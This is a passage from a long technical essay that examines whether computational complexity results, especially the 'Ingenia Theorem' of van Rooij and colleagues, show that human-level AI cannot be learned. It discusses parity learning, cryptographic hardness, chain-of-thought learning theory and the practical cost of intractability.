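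The first is that the proof only needs a learner that copes with every polynomial-time sampleable distribution, not every conceivable one. Blanc, Koch and colleagues, in work for a 2026 theory conference, describe a set of rules that no learner can learn without exponentially many examples if the examples may come from any distribution. If a fast program has to generate the examples, a fast learner can learn the same rules. The distributions that make the rules hard to learn are so intricate that no fast process can produce them, so they arguably never occur in the real world.

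Hirahara's distributions can't be dismissed in that way, because they are sampleable, meaning that a circuit of modest size can generate them. Human behaviour is also sampleable if minds are computers that work reasonably fast. This is a reason to think that the theorem covers the right kind of distribution and not just mathematical curiosities. But some sampleable distributions are very hard to learn, while others, such as labelled images of bright and dark scenes, are easy. Knowing that human behaviour is sampleable therefore doesn't tell us whether it is hard to learn.

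The second answer is that human cognition, unlike sorting photographs, is domain-general. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* says in a footnote that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", but that the theorem rules out such prediction across all domains. The article also distinguishes tasks, such as classifying ImageNet images, from capacities, such as vision, which people use in countless tasks. Van Rooij and colleagues likewise hold that capacities such as language, reasoning and perception operate on an unbounded set of situations, and that no model with a fixed problem space can capture them.

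This would answer the examples of ImageNet and brightness if the proof used breadth, but it doesn't. Each of Hirahara's distributions is itself a narrow task, in which strings of a fixed length receive one of two labels. The proof therefore gives no reason why broad tasks should be hard to learn and narrow ones easy, though a different argument might.

One could build that argument on a remark in the 2024 article, which describes AGI as able to use arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems. If people can learn any rule that a short, fast program can express, a machine that matches people must be able to do the same, and the theorem shows that no fast machine can. But people may be fast machines themselves. Van Rooij and colleagues explicitly allow for this possibility, which van Rooij has called the tractable cognition thesis. If people learn by a fast computation, the theorem applies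 to them, so they can't learn every such rule either. A person who studied thousands of Hirahara's labelled strings would presumably go on guessing, so a machine that also guessed would be behaving as a human does.

### Attempts to repair the proof

Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof but takes no position on whether this is possible. One way would be to define the distribution of human behaviour, D, mathematically. Without an exact definition of D, nobody can prove that a hard problem reduces to learning it, and he says one might at most check such a reduction empirically.

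Guerzhoy argues that both the situations people face and their responses are highly structured, in reply to the possible defence that human behaviour is so varied as to be almost arbitrary. A situation might be a photograph, which has a layered structure that random dots lack, and a response might be a chess move, which follows the rules of chess and other regularities. This structure rules out many distributions in advance. Human behaviour may still be hard to learn, but a defender of the proof has to write down the constraints and show that some family of provably hard distributions satisfies them.

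An exact definition of one distribution would still not be enough. Suppose D is the behaviour of the people alive today. If computationalism is right, some finite program reproduces it. A method that ignores all the samples and prints that program is fast and always succeeds, so the problem is formally tractable. Nobody can use this method, because nobody knows what to print, but NP-hardness is about whether a fast method exists, not whether anyone can find it. Guerzhoy makes the general point that a good model exists for any particular computable function.

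Repairing the theorem would therefore require a family of distributions varied enough to encode an NP-hard problem, with every member still describing recognisably human behaviour. The behaviour of all possible human societies might form such a family, but van Rooij and colleagues do not define one.

Another repair to the proof starts from the claim that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If so, human behaviour includes the inputs and outputs of arbitrary programs, and some programs are very hard to reconstruct from their inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy doubts that people execute arbitrary algorithms. Human working memory is small, so people write down intermediate steps, and data that include these steps may make learning easier. People may also execute only algorithms that are already known, or close to known ones. He thinks the learning problem would very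 likely be tractable if the training data contained code for all of these algorithms, but he acknowledges that nobody has written code that produces human-like behaviour in general.

The fact that people can carry out any algorithm also does not show that they follow hidden ones. When someone follows written instructions, the instructions are part of the situation, so a machine that can read and execute them can produce the same result. Engineers have built such machines since the 1940s. The learner faces a hard problem only if it has to reconstruct instructions that are missing from its data. The defender would have to prove that people regularly follow such hidden algorithms, that the algorithms are varied enough to be hard to learn, and that they cannot be inferred from anything else in the data.

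The remaining way to repair the proof is to identify a part of human behaviour that certainly cannot be learned. Guerzhoy's example is a message that someone encrypts with a one-time pad, which is a secret random string as long as the message. The sender combines the two bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. To a learner without the pad, every string of the right length is equally likely, so it cannot predict the result, however much time it has. Guerzhoy calls this problem neither natural nor interesting, because anyone can make learning impossible by withholding the crucial information. It is also a poor example of intractability. If the pad is not part of the situation, the sender might write any string of the right length, so a program that prints random bits already behaves as a human might.

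A cipher with a short key that the sender reuses would be a better example for the defender. Each message then has one correct encryption, and a short program containing the key can compute it quickly. If the cipher is secure, no fast learner can learn from old examples how to encrypt new messages. So this part of human behaviour is hard to learn, given the usual assumptions of cryptography. But people without the key would fail too, so failure doesn't put a machine below the human level.

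Guerzhoy requires the unlearnable part in any repair of this kind to be of interest in itself. The defender would also have to deal with the low standard in the formal definition, because a program that fails completely on encrypted messages can still beat chance overall by doing well on ordinary conversation. To prove a theorem about the whole from one hard part, the defender would need to require good performance in nearly every kind of situation, which is a much more demanding goal than the one in the 2024 proof.

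### What survives

The Ingenia Theorem remains true as a statement about general learning. No fast method succeeds on every polynomial-time sampleable distribution, though each method may fail on a different one. In his 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy describes the result as a proof that systems like language models cannot learn certain sampleable functions. This differs from the main claim about human-level AI.

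Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is learnable, and he says he has not proved the theorem's headline claim false. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. He accepts that engineers may never discover a learning method with the right preferences for the task, though he knows of no proof that they can't. If someone does build a system with human-level language, he expects that to happen before anyone formally proves it possible.

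## How hardness depends on what the learner is given and may return

Even if someone repaired the Ingenia Theorem so that it concerned only human behaviour, it would still be about a learner that receives random situation-behaviour pairs and must return a program of limited length. An engineer can work under different conditions, for instance by asking people questions or by training on the steps they write down when solving problems. How hard a learning problem is depends on what the learner is given and what it may return, and a small change in either can make an intractable problem easy.

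### Parity

A lamp that lights when an odd number of its connected switches are on follows a rule theorists call a parity. Each switch is a bit, and the learner must find which bits affect the lamp. With 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers, about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

If the data contain no errors, the learner can use Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations. Suppose the lamp is lit when only switches 1 and 2 are on, and dark when only 2 and 3 are on. The first trial shows that exactly one of 1 and 2 is connected, and the second that 2 and 3 are either both connected or both not. So exactly one of 1 and 3 is connected, whether or not switch 2 is. Each such step removes a switch from an equation. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) notes that the number of examples required grows only in proportion to the number of bits.

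This method fails when some labels are wrong, because combining equations also combines their errors. If 5% of the labels are wrong, an equation that combines fifty examples is right only 50.3% of the time. The learner could instead draw batches of 100 examples until one has no errors. About one batch in 170 is error-free, so 100 bits are still manageable. With 1,000 bits, the learner needs an error-free batch of 1,000 examples, and only about one in 2 × 10²² is. Cleverer methods exist, but no known method runs in polynomial time. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) reports that theorists widely conjecture that none exists.

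The problem is much easier if the learner knows that only three of the 100 bits affect the answer. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits, and a computer can test them all quickly. After thirty examples without errors, the chance that at least one wrong choice still fits is about 1 in 6,600. If some examples contain errors, the learner can take more examples and pick the choice that fits best.

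Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical settings in the direction that reduces its error. Parity offers almost no such direction, because a learner that has identified 99 of 100 relevant bits still predicts no better than chance. Shoshani and Shamir proved that a standard form of gradient descent, applied to a standard network with one inner layer, needs a number of steps exponential in the number of relevant bits, even though a small network of this type can compute the parity. In an experiment in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), a network trained to tell whether a 13-by-13 grid contained an odd number of black squares learned its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

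The failure also depends on the network. Shoshani and Shamir point out that gradient descent can learn any parity if an engineer designs the network so that training carries out Gaussian elimination. When the parity depends on only a few bits, ordinary training works, and *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it needs close to the theoretical minimum of computation for such learners.

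### How long the program may be

Learning theorists call a learner proper if it must return a rule of the same form as the true one, and improper if it may return any fast program. Suppose a bank grants a loan to anyone who meets all the conditions on at least one of three lists. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved that learning the bank's rule is NP-hard if the learner has to return three such lists. But a learner that may return a longer rule in another form can quickly find one that predicts the bank's decisions almost perfectly.

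In AI-by-Learning, the program can't exceed K bits, and K can be as small as the length of the shortest program that works. Hirahara's theorem shows that learning remains hard even if the program may be longer than the shortest one by a factor that grows with n, though more slowly than any fixed power of n. If the program may be much longer than that, the hard cases become easy to learn. In the perfect case, their labels follow a parity, meaning that each label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. For situations of 800 bits, a list marking which bits count takes up 800 bits, or 100 bytes. A learner that may return a 1,000-byte program can therefore find a parity by Gaussian elimination and predict every label.

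A company that wants human-like AI can use any program that behaves like a person and fits on its machines, even if it isn't the shortest one. So the sceptic has to show that learning stays hard when the learner may return any fast program, and the Ingenia Theorem does not show this.

As Hirahara recounts, Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 why it is difficult to prove that improper learning is NP-hard. They studied reductions that fix all their queries to the learner in advance, and found that no such reduction can provide a proof unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is an infinite series of complexity classes built on NP, and most theorists believe that its levels are all different, which would mean it does not collapse. Hirahara also calculates that widening the slack in his theorem to a factor of 1.01n would settle the open question of whether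 NP must be hard on typical inputs if it is hard on the worst ones.

These are obstacles to a proof, but improper learning may still be hard. Goldberg and colleagues make more progress with their two extra assumptions, under which it is NP-hard to tell a function with a small circuit from one that even vastly larger circuits cannot approximate. But together the two assumptions also imply that secure public-key encryption is possible, which is enough to make improper learning hard without relying on NP-hardness.

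### Whether the learner can ask questions

The link between cryptography and learning goes back to Michael Kearns and Valiant. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can read it. An eavesdropper can therefore make training data without the key, by encrypting random bits and labelling each result with the bit it came from. A short, fast program that contains the key predicts every label. If a fast learner could find any program that predicted new labels well, the eavesdropper could use that program to read other people's messages. So if the encryption is secure, no such learner exists, whatever the form or length of the program it may return, and the result covers improper learning.

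Kearns and Valiant proved in this way that even finite automata are hard to learn from random examples. A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. But in 1987 Dana Angluin had shown that a learner can identify any finite automaton in polynomial time if it may ask whether the automaton accepts a particular string, and may also propose a complete automaton and receive a counterexample if the proposal is wrong.

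Suppose a machine accepts a string if the number of 1s in it is divisible by three. The learner asks about "1" and "11", and the machine rejects both, so they might lead to the same state. The learner then adds another 1 to each. The machine still rejects "11" but accepts "111", so "1" and "11" must lead to different states. Angluin's method keeps a table of such tests, and every counterexample leads it to at least one new state. The learner therefore needs at most 49 counterexamples to learn a machine with fifty states exactly. If nobody can supply counterexamples, the learner can look for them by testing its proposal on random strings, but the resulting machine is then only almost always right.

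Sometimes the learner need only choose how the examples are drawn, without asking about particular cases. Suppose an experimenter with 100 switches turns each one on with a probability of 1%. In 10,000 trials, each switch will be the only one on about 37 times. If the lamp is lit in most of those 37 trials, the switch is connected, and errors in 5% of the labels hardly matter. Medvedev and colleagues prove that a mixture of such trials and ordinary random ones is enough to learn any parity on d bits from noisy labels, using roughly d² examples and d³ steps. The same mixture works for every parity, so the experimenter needn't know beforehand which switches are connected, and the learned rule also works on ordinary random inputs.

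They also prove that, if the training examples may depend on the rule, a specially built network can learn any rule that a small circuit can compute. They call this a form of cheating, because the choice of examples encodes the rule. Whether an ordinary network could learn such rules without relying on a code of this kind is an open question.

Ingenia receives a random sample of human behaviour and can't choose the situations, whereas real engineers can pay people to respond to situations in which a model does badly, or ask them to correct its answers. A lower bound for Ingenia therefore need not apply to real engineers, even if it holds for human behaviour. However, cryptographers believe that some functions are hard to learn even for someone who may choose the inputs. These pseudorandom functions are quick to compute with a key but look random to anyone without it. Nobody has proved that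 human behaviour is more like a finite automaton than like a pseudorandom function. People are also less reliable than the ideal informant in Angluin's theorem, since they often can't tell what they would do in an unfamiliar situation.

### Whether the data show the steps

Parity becomes almost trivial to learn if each example includes the running total, odd or even, after every switch. To find out whether switch 37 is connected, the learner looks at any example in which it is on and checks whether the total changed at that point. The learner then solves a hundred small problems instead of searching among 2¹⁰⁰ answers, and fourteen random examples give a 99% chance that every switch has been on at least once.

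Joshi, Vardi and colleagues study this effect in general in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025). They consider a rule that reads a string and adds one symbol to it, then reads the longer string and adds another, as a language model does. The symbol added at step T is the answer, and the symbols added before it are the chain of thought. The number of examples needed to learn the rule depends on the VC dimension of the class of rules, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label with every possible pattern of yes and no. The table gives the bounds for a class of VC dimension d, leaving out constants and the dependence on the required accuracy. The last column is for rules that take a weighted vote among the most recent bits.

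| What the learner sees | Examples needed | Time, for weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | up to about d × T | No polynomial method, if standard cryptography is secure |
| Every step | about d × log T | Polynomial |

If d is 100 and the number of steps, T, is 1,000, the bounds are about 100,000 examples if the learner isn't shown the steps and 1,000 if it is. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, have since proved that the number of examples required need not grow with T when the steps are shown. When they aren't, it can grow at almost any rate up to linear in T, depending on the class. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which one wrong step makes the whole chain wrong, and still obtains the rate for learning a single step.

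For weighted votes, seeing the steps helps more with computing time than with the number of examples needed. Even without the steps, about d² examples contain enough information to learn the rule, however long the chain, but no fast method can learn it from them unless standard cryptography fails.

Joshi and colleagues then construct a class of rules that can imitate any program. They describe a program as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and whose next move depends only on its current state and the symbol it is reading. A machine with 1,000 states and three symbols has a table of 3,000 instructions. It carries out one of these instructions at each step, and anyone watching can copy that instruction down. A fast learner can therefore learn any short, fast program from complete records of its runs, whatever distribution the inputs come from. The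 Ingenia Theorem also concerns every distribution for which a short program works, but there the learner sees only the program's inputs and outputs.

Experiments with parity agree with the theory. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers, the type of network behind language models, scored 100% at every length from 8 to 256 bits after training on written steps. With the steps erased, their scores fell to between 49.3% and 50.9%. When the training data gave the correct running total at every position, other models learned to answer without writing anything in 15 of 18 training runs.

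A network may also need the steps only during training. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, prove that a simplified transformer can learn a hidden parity with the steps written out and then compute it directly as the trainers remove the steps one at a time. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has a similar theorem for parities in which a fixed share of all the bits count. It contrasts this with training on final answers alone, where no method of repeated small adjustments makes progress with a feasible number of samples and queries. Tsilivis and colleagues also used step removal to train transformers to count without writing out the steps. The more steps they removed, the worse the models did on unfamiliar kinds of input.

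How much these results help an engineer depends on how much of their thinking people write down. The theorems assume a complete record, but a proof or a recipe shows only many of the steps, and a chess player's sudden hunch shows none. Records from different people may also conflict. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, consider two sources that always reach the same correct answer by different correct steps. If each source contributes only the cases in which its steps are uninformative, learning is as hard as breaking certain ciphers, even though the learner knows which source wrote each example. The learner can produce two chains of steps, one of which is almost certainly right, but it can't tell which. The difficulty disappears if the learner can choose batches of examples and have a single source work through each batch, because it can then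 concentrate on the cases it still gets wrong.

So giving the learner the steps can remove the kind of hardness the 2024 proof relies on, but nobody has shown that the available records of human thought are complete or uniform enough for this. Joshi, Magen and colleagues leave open the question of when learning stays hard if some of the steps are missing.

### What the learner expects beforehand

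According to the no-free-lunch theorem, every learner predicts unseen cases no better than chance when averaged over all possible rules. The earlier example with three yes-or-no facts is a small instance of this, because the rules that fitted the data were evenly split on every remaining situation. Someone might conclude that no machine can learn human behaviour unless its makers already know what to look for.

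The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible rules, and most of them are irrelevant if human behaviour comes from a program that fits in a brain. There are 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ yes-or-no rules for situations of 100 bits. Programs of up to a trillion bits can express only a vanishing share of these rules, fewer than 2 to the power of a trillion plus one. A learner that considers only programs of up to K bits needs a number of examples roughly proportional to K, so a very mild inductive bias is enough to limit the data needed. The learner must still find the program quickly, but the no-free-lunch theorem is not about computing time. AI-by-Learning excludes long programs from the start. Guerzhoy accepts that inductive bias is not directly at issue in the 2024 proof, but argues that any proof about one particular distribution would have to deal with it, because a learner may have just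 the right bias for that distribution.

Convolutional networks are his example of a well-chosen bias. They apply the same small detectors to every part of an image. This suits photographs because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere in them.

Neural networks also have biases that nobody designed for a particular task, such as a tendency to learn the easy part of a rule first. In one experiment in *Ceiling of a Task*, transformers had to track which of 60 states a system was in without writing down any steps. The states fall into fifteen groups of four, and the group is easier to track than the state. After 128 moves, the models always identified the right group but identified the right state only a quarter of the time, which is the rate expected from picking one of the four at random.

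A rule with a short description can still be hard to learn. The parity of all 100 bits takes one line of code, yet gradient descent struggles with it. Training works best when a partial grasp of the rule already improves the predictions, because the learner can then improve gradually. Much of human behaviour seems to be of this kind. Someone who knows only that people answer greetings with greetings can predict a little of what they say, and each further regularity improves the predictions. This is a reason to expect progress, but it doesn't show that progress will continue to human level. Some abilities might be like parity, where a partial grasp doesn't improve the predictions, and no one has found a way to rule this out for the whole of human behaviour.

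### Predicting in probabilities

Most of these results concern learners that must give a definite answer. Language models instead assign a probability to each possible next word. Fortnow (2026) argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity* that this is a source of their power, because a model can treat whatever is too complicated to predict as random.

Fortnow's main theorem concerns a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from a truly random one. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has 1,000, at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings ever appear, so the outputs are far from uniformly distributed. He proves that if a model learns from these outputs, can quickly compute the probability it assigns to any string, and fits the outputs at least as well as the uniform distribution does, then the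 model must itself be almost exactly uniform.

In the proof, f(x) is the logarithm of the ratio of the uniform probability of a string x to the probability that the model assigns to x.

1. The model fits the generator's outputs at least as well as the uniform distribution does, so the average of f over those outputs is at most zero.
2. A fast program can compute f. If its average over truly random strings were noticeably different, f could be used to tell the two kinds of string apart, which is impossible by assumption. So the average over random strings is at most negligibly above zero.
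3. That second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly the model fits the uniform distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. Since it is almost zero, the model is almost uniform.

The second step also requires that the model never assign an extremely small probability to any string. Fortnow shows that typical neural networks meet this requirement.

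In this case the model has completely failed to learn the true source, but no fast observer could tell its strings from the real ones. The same could be true of human behaviour. A system only has to produce replies that observers can't distinguish from a person's, which doesn't require predicting what a particular person will say next. Where human choices look random to every fast observer, the system can choose at random.

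However, the theorem describes the best model that a fast program can represent, and training may not find it. In Fortnow's own example, each string is an encrypted message followed by the message itself. A fast program that contains the key can predict the second half from the first, so a very good model exists, but a learner that found it would have broken the cipher. Similarly, in noisy parity, a program that contains the positions of the relevant bits predicts 95% of the labels, but a learner that can't find those bits can only guess at chance. A learner that predicts in probabilities doesn't have to predict what no fast program can, but this doesn't help it find a fast program that would predict better.

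### Hardness on average

Ciphers give the sceptic a better argument than NP-hardness does, because a secure cipher is hard to break for almost every key and almost every message. So if a family of rules contains a cipher, a learner fails on nearly all the rules that come from the cipher. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) shows that certain simple circuits are hard to learn even when every input is equally likely. It also proves a limit on how fast anyone can learn neural networks with only a constant number of inner units. Both results rest on a cryptographic assumption.

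Learning is hard on average, in the relevant sense, only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and all of cryptography needs them. The sceptic must therefore assume more than that NP problems are hard on average. Pessiland is theorists' name for a hypothetical world in which NP problems are hard on average but cryptography is impossible. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) note that many learning tasks would be easy on average in such a world, and they have proposed calling it Learnabilica for that reason.

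Hirahara and Nanashima study the problem of estimating, from labelled examples, the length of the shortest program that fits nearly all of them. They write ℓ for the complexity of the source of the examples. NP is hard on average exactly when no fast algorithm can estimate the length, in typical cases, to within a factor slightly smaller than ℓ. One-way functions exist exactly when no fast algorithm can do so to within a factor of a certain constant times ℓ. Because these factors are so close, Hirahara and Nanashima think it very unlikely that we live in Pessiland, where NP is hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. If they are right, the sceptic needs to assume only that NP is hard on average. But the typical cases in these theorems come from the reduction that proves them, and nothing connects those cases with people.

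A sceptic who wanted to apply average-case hardness to human behaviour would have to find something in it that works like a cipher. The key would have to be something all people have but a machine can't work out from their behaviour. Encrypted messages don't qualify, because most people can't read them either. The obvious candidate for the key is something people are born with. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, which is plenty of room for a key.

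One objection is that natural selection also proceeds by small improvements. Having most of a cipher's key earns no reward, so selection could no more have found a particular key than gradient descent can find a large parity. But selection did not need to find a particular key. Anyone can set a random password in a second that someone else may need longer than the age of the universe to guess, and the sceptic could suggest that evolution fixed some shared human quirks by accident in the same way. Such quirks would matter more for human-like machines than for human-level ones, since a machine can do a job well without sharing arbitrary human habits. The sceptic would also have to show that engineers could not discover the quirks even by questioning people, reading their written working and studying their brains.

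## From asymptotic hardness to real cost

If someone found something like a cipher in human behaviour and used it to repair the Ingenia Theorem, no polynomial-time method could learn to behave as people do in situations of every size. An engineer with a fixed budget would still need to know what this means for a particular project. Van Rooij and colleagues draw three practical conclusions from their theorem: that nobody can consistently call AGI inevitable, that attempts to build it will cost an astronomical amount, and that building a mind in parts won't help.

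### Inevitability

Van Rooij and colleagues say that anyone who calls success inevitable must prove that a fast enough procedure exists. Since the theorem rules out a tractable one, they conclude that it is contradictory to say we are on a fast track to inevitable AGI.

This doesn't follow, because a procedure can be intractable and still finish in a realistic time. Tractability describes how the work grows across inputs of every size, but an engineer only needs to succeed at one size. For example, theorists have proved, without assuming that P and NP differ, that no polynomial-time method plays perfect chess on boards of every size. Yet IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Calling this inevitable in 1990 would not have contradicted any theorem, because a real board has 64 squares and the computer only had to play better than a person.

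The demand for a proof is also stricter than the ordinary use of "inevitable". Doctors say bacteria will inevitably become resistant to a new antibiotic. They have no proof, but they know the mechanism and have seen it happen with earlier drugs. A company that calls AGI inevitable should offer evidence of that kind. If it has none, its claim is unsupported whether or not the Ingenia Theorem covers human behaviour.

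### What intractable growth costs

According to van Rooij and colleagues, any attempt to scale up to real-world situations "will necessarily consume an *astronomical* amount of resources", including time and samples. An earlier paper, *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing* (van Rooij, 2015), gives an example of the times involved. At 1,000 steps a second, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 12 days when n is 30 and 35,000 years when n is 50.

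These figures depend on the choice of 2ⁿ, which the paper uses only as an example and NP-hardness does not guarantee. Many formulas grow faster than every fixed power of n, but their costs differ widely at any given n. The table compares three of them with two polynomials.

| Steps | Tractable? | n = 800 | n = 8,000 | n = 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | yes | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
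| n¹⁰ | yes | 10²⁹ | 10³⁹ | 10⁴⁹ |
| 2^(n/100) | no | 256 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴¹ |
| 2^√n | no | 3 × 10⁸ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 10⁸⁵ |
| 2ⁿ | no | 10²⁴¹ | 10²⁴⁰⁸ | 10²⁴⁰⁸² |

A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second performs about 3 × 10²⁵ a year. When n is 800, the length in bits of a typed message of 100 characters, a tractable method that takes n¹⁰ steps would run for about 3,400 years, while intractable methods that take 2^(n/100) or 2^√n steps would each finish in less than a billionth of a second. When n is 8,000, the 2^(n/100) method would take two weeks and the 2^√n method 27 years. At 80,000, both intractable methods would take far too long to be practical, but a method that takes 2^(n/1,000,000) steps, which is also intractable, would finish almost instantly.

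The value of faster hardware also depends on the formula. If a problem of n bits takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more bits in the same time. If it takes 2^√n steps, the faster computer can go from 8,000 bits to nearly 9,900.

Nobody knows which formula would apply to human behaviour, or what n should be. For a reply to a short message, n might be 800. But van Rooij's example of someone who suddenly needs something they learned half a lifetime ago suggests a far larger number. A person who hears 10,000 words a day for forty years hears 146 million words, or about seven billion bits of text. If all of it counts as part of the situation, even a method that needs n³ steps would take the supercomputer about 11,000 years. The problem may be much smaller than n suggests if only a few facts matter in each situation and a learner can find out which, as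 when only three of the 100 switches affect the lamp.

The claim about samples doesn't follow from the theorem and would need a separate argument. The number of examples a learner needs grows only in proportion to the permitted length of the program. If the answers are yes or no, for instance, a program that is right less than 55% of the time has a probability below 0.55ᵐ of answering all m random examples correctly. So 1.2 trillion examples almost certainly rule out every such program of up to a trillion bits.

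Some critics go further and dismiss complexity theory altogether. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 forum post, argues that its results have no practical bearing on what AI systems or people can do, because any particular case may have a regularity that a solver can exploit. That claim is too strong. A comment under the post predicts that some ciphers will resist even a superintelligence, and banks already rely on ciphers being too hard to break in practice.

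Cryptographers estimate how much computation it would take to break a cipher by fixing the key length, counting the steps in the best known attack, and testing attacks on shorter keys or weakened versions of the cipher, rather than by relying on a theorem about growth. If the best attack on a 128-bit key is to try every possibility, the supercomputer above would need about eleven trillion years. A sceptic about AGI could make a similar estimate by describing a particular learning problem, fixing its size and counting the steps of the best known method. Van Rooij and colleagues have not done this for human behaviour, so they cannot conclude "astronomical" from the theorem.

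### Hard problems that people solve anyway

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. It is NP-hard. There are about 60 quadrillion possible tours of 20 cities, and for 85,900 cities the number of tours has more than 386,000 digits. The essayist Gwern Branwen points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that programs have nevertheless solved a problem of that size exactly. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest. We can know this without knowing the shortest tour, because other programs can prove that no tour is shorter than a certain length.

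Branwen was answering a different argument from van Rooij and colleagues'. The writer Ramez Naam had argued that AI systems could not improve themselves explosively, because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Branwen lists ways around such difficulty, but some of them, such as using random choices or accepting an approximate answer, don't help against the Ingenia Theorem. The theorem already allows for both, since the learner may use randomness, may usually fail and needs only a slight advantage over chance. Of the theorem's requirements that still matter, an engineer can relax only the limit on the program's length. As the case of parity showed, allowing a longer program makes Hirahara's hard examples easy.

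Other items on the list do apply. One is to exploit special features of the cases at hand. A theorem shows that sorting a million exam papers by comparing them two at a time takes at least 18 million comparisons in the worst case. But the theorem doesn't apply to sorting by reading the marks. A clerk who knows that the marks run from 0 to 100 can put each paper on one of 101 piles and handle it only once.

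Protein folding is a similar case, which Naam cited as an example of exponential difficulty. Predicting how an arbitrary chain of molecules will fold is NP-hard in standard mathematical models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since learned to predict the shapes of many natural proteins accurately. Natural proteins are not arbitrary chains, because natural selection tends to remove proteins that fold unreliably, which are usually no use to the organism.

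Van Rooij makes much the same point to cognitive scientists in a 2015 paper. If a theory of some mental capacity turns out to be intractable, she writes, the theory may be too general rather than wrong about the mind, because it covers inputs the capacity never has to deal with. She therefore advises theorists to look for tractable special cases that are still broad enough to describe the capacity. AI-by-Learning is also a general description of a task, so the same advice applies. Even if no fast method could learn the behavior of some possible human societies, the people an engineer wants to imitate might not belong to one of those societies.

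Branwen also quotes Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots could outdo humanity with imperfect rules of thumb, as long as these worked better than the ones people inherited from evolution. They would not need to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly. If P and NP differ, that limits brains as much as computers, so it gives people no advantage. This is a good reply to the claim that human-level performance requires solving intractable problems, but a weaker one to van Rooij and colleagues, who accept that a good program may run quickly and deny that a learner can find it.

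However, Aaronson's standard also changes what the learner has to find. A program that only has to be human-level can use any rules that work, while a human-like one must reproduce people's rules of thumb, including their mistakes. The makers of a human-level program can often test its rules without consulting human behaviour, for example by checking whether a route is short or a proof is valid, but AI-by-Learning gives the learner no such test.

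### Building a mind in parts

Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction that an engineer cannot get around the theorem by training separate systems for language, vision and planning and then connecting them. The theorem rules out a fast method for making the whole mind, so if making the parts is feasible, joining them must be infeasible.

This is valid only if building in parts uses the same information as building the whole. Ingenia sees only situations and behaviours, but an engineer can give each part its own training data. Suppose a lamp has 1,000 switches and 5% of the labels are wrong, which makes its wiring a noisy parity that no known method can learn in polynomial time. If the data also include the running total after each switch, the learner can again check the switches one at a time. Even with 5% of those totals wrong, each check is right about nine times out of ten, so a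 majority over a few dozen trials almost always gives the right answer. The engineer then has 1,000 easy parts and runs them in sequence. This doesn't contradict the hardness of the original problem, because the running totals are extra information.

The sceptic can answer that nobody has such data for the human mind. Scientists don't agree on what its parts are, and no one has a record of everything that passes between perception and planning. Van Rooij and colleagues also doubt that language or reasoning is a smaller problem than the whole, since each can draw on anything a person knows. These difficulties are serious for anyone who wants to copy the mind's organisation, but they matter less to an engineer who chooses different parts, such as a language model connected to a calculator and a search engine, and only wants the combination to perform well.

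The proof by contradiction also doesn't account for savings that leave the problem technically intractable. Suppose learning takes 2ⁿ steps for an n-bit problem, and an engineer can split a 100-bit problem into two independent halves. Together, the halves take 2⁵¹ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰, a reduction of more than 500 trillion times. At a billion steps a second, this cuts the time from trillions of years to a few weeks. The number of steps still grows exponentially with n, so the saving doesn't contradict the theorem. How much an engineer can save this way depends on how independent the parts are, which can't be determined from the theorem.

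### Fast minds

People answer questions and catch balls within seconds, and a brain has limited resources. In 2008, van Rooij used this to defend the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that people can have only cognitive capacities that require a realistic amount of computation. A psychologist might propose, for example, that people always choose the best possible plan. If finding the best plan is NP-hard, the thesis implies that the proposal can't be right for plans in general, even if it fits experiments with small problems.

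Some psychologists, such as Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, thought they could avoid this constraint. They argued that people may behave as if they had calculated the best response without calculating it, just as birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, examine five interpretations of this claim and find that none removes the problem. For instance, if people follow rules of thumb, their answers must differ from the best ones in infinitely many cases, so the theory that they choose the best response misdescribes them. A correct theory would describe what the rules of thumb produce.

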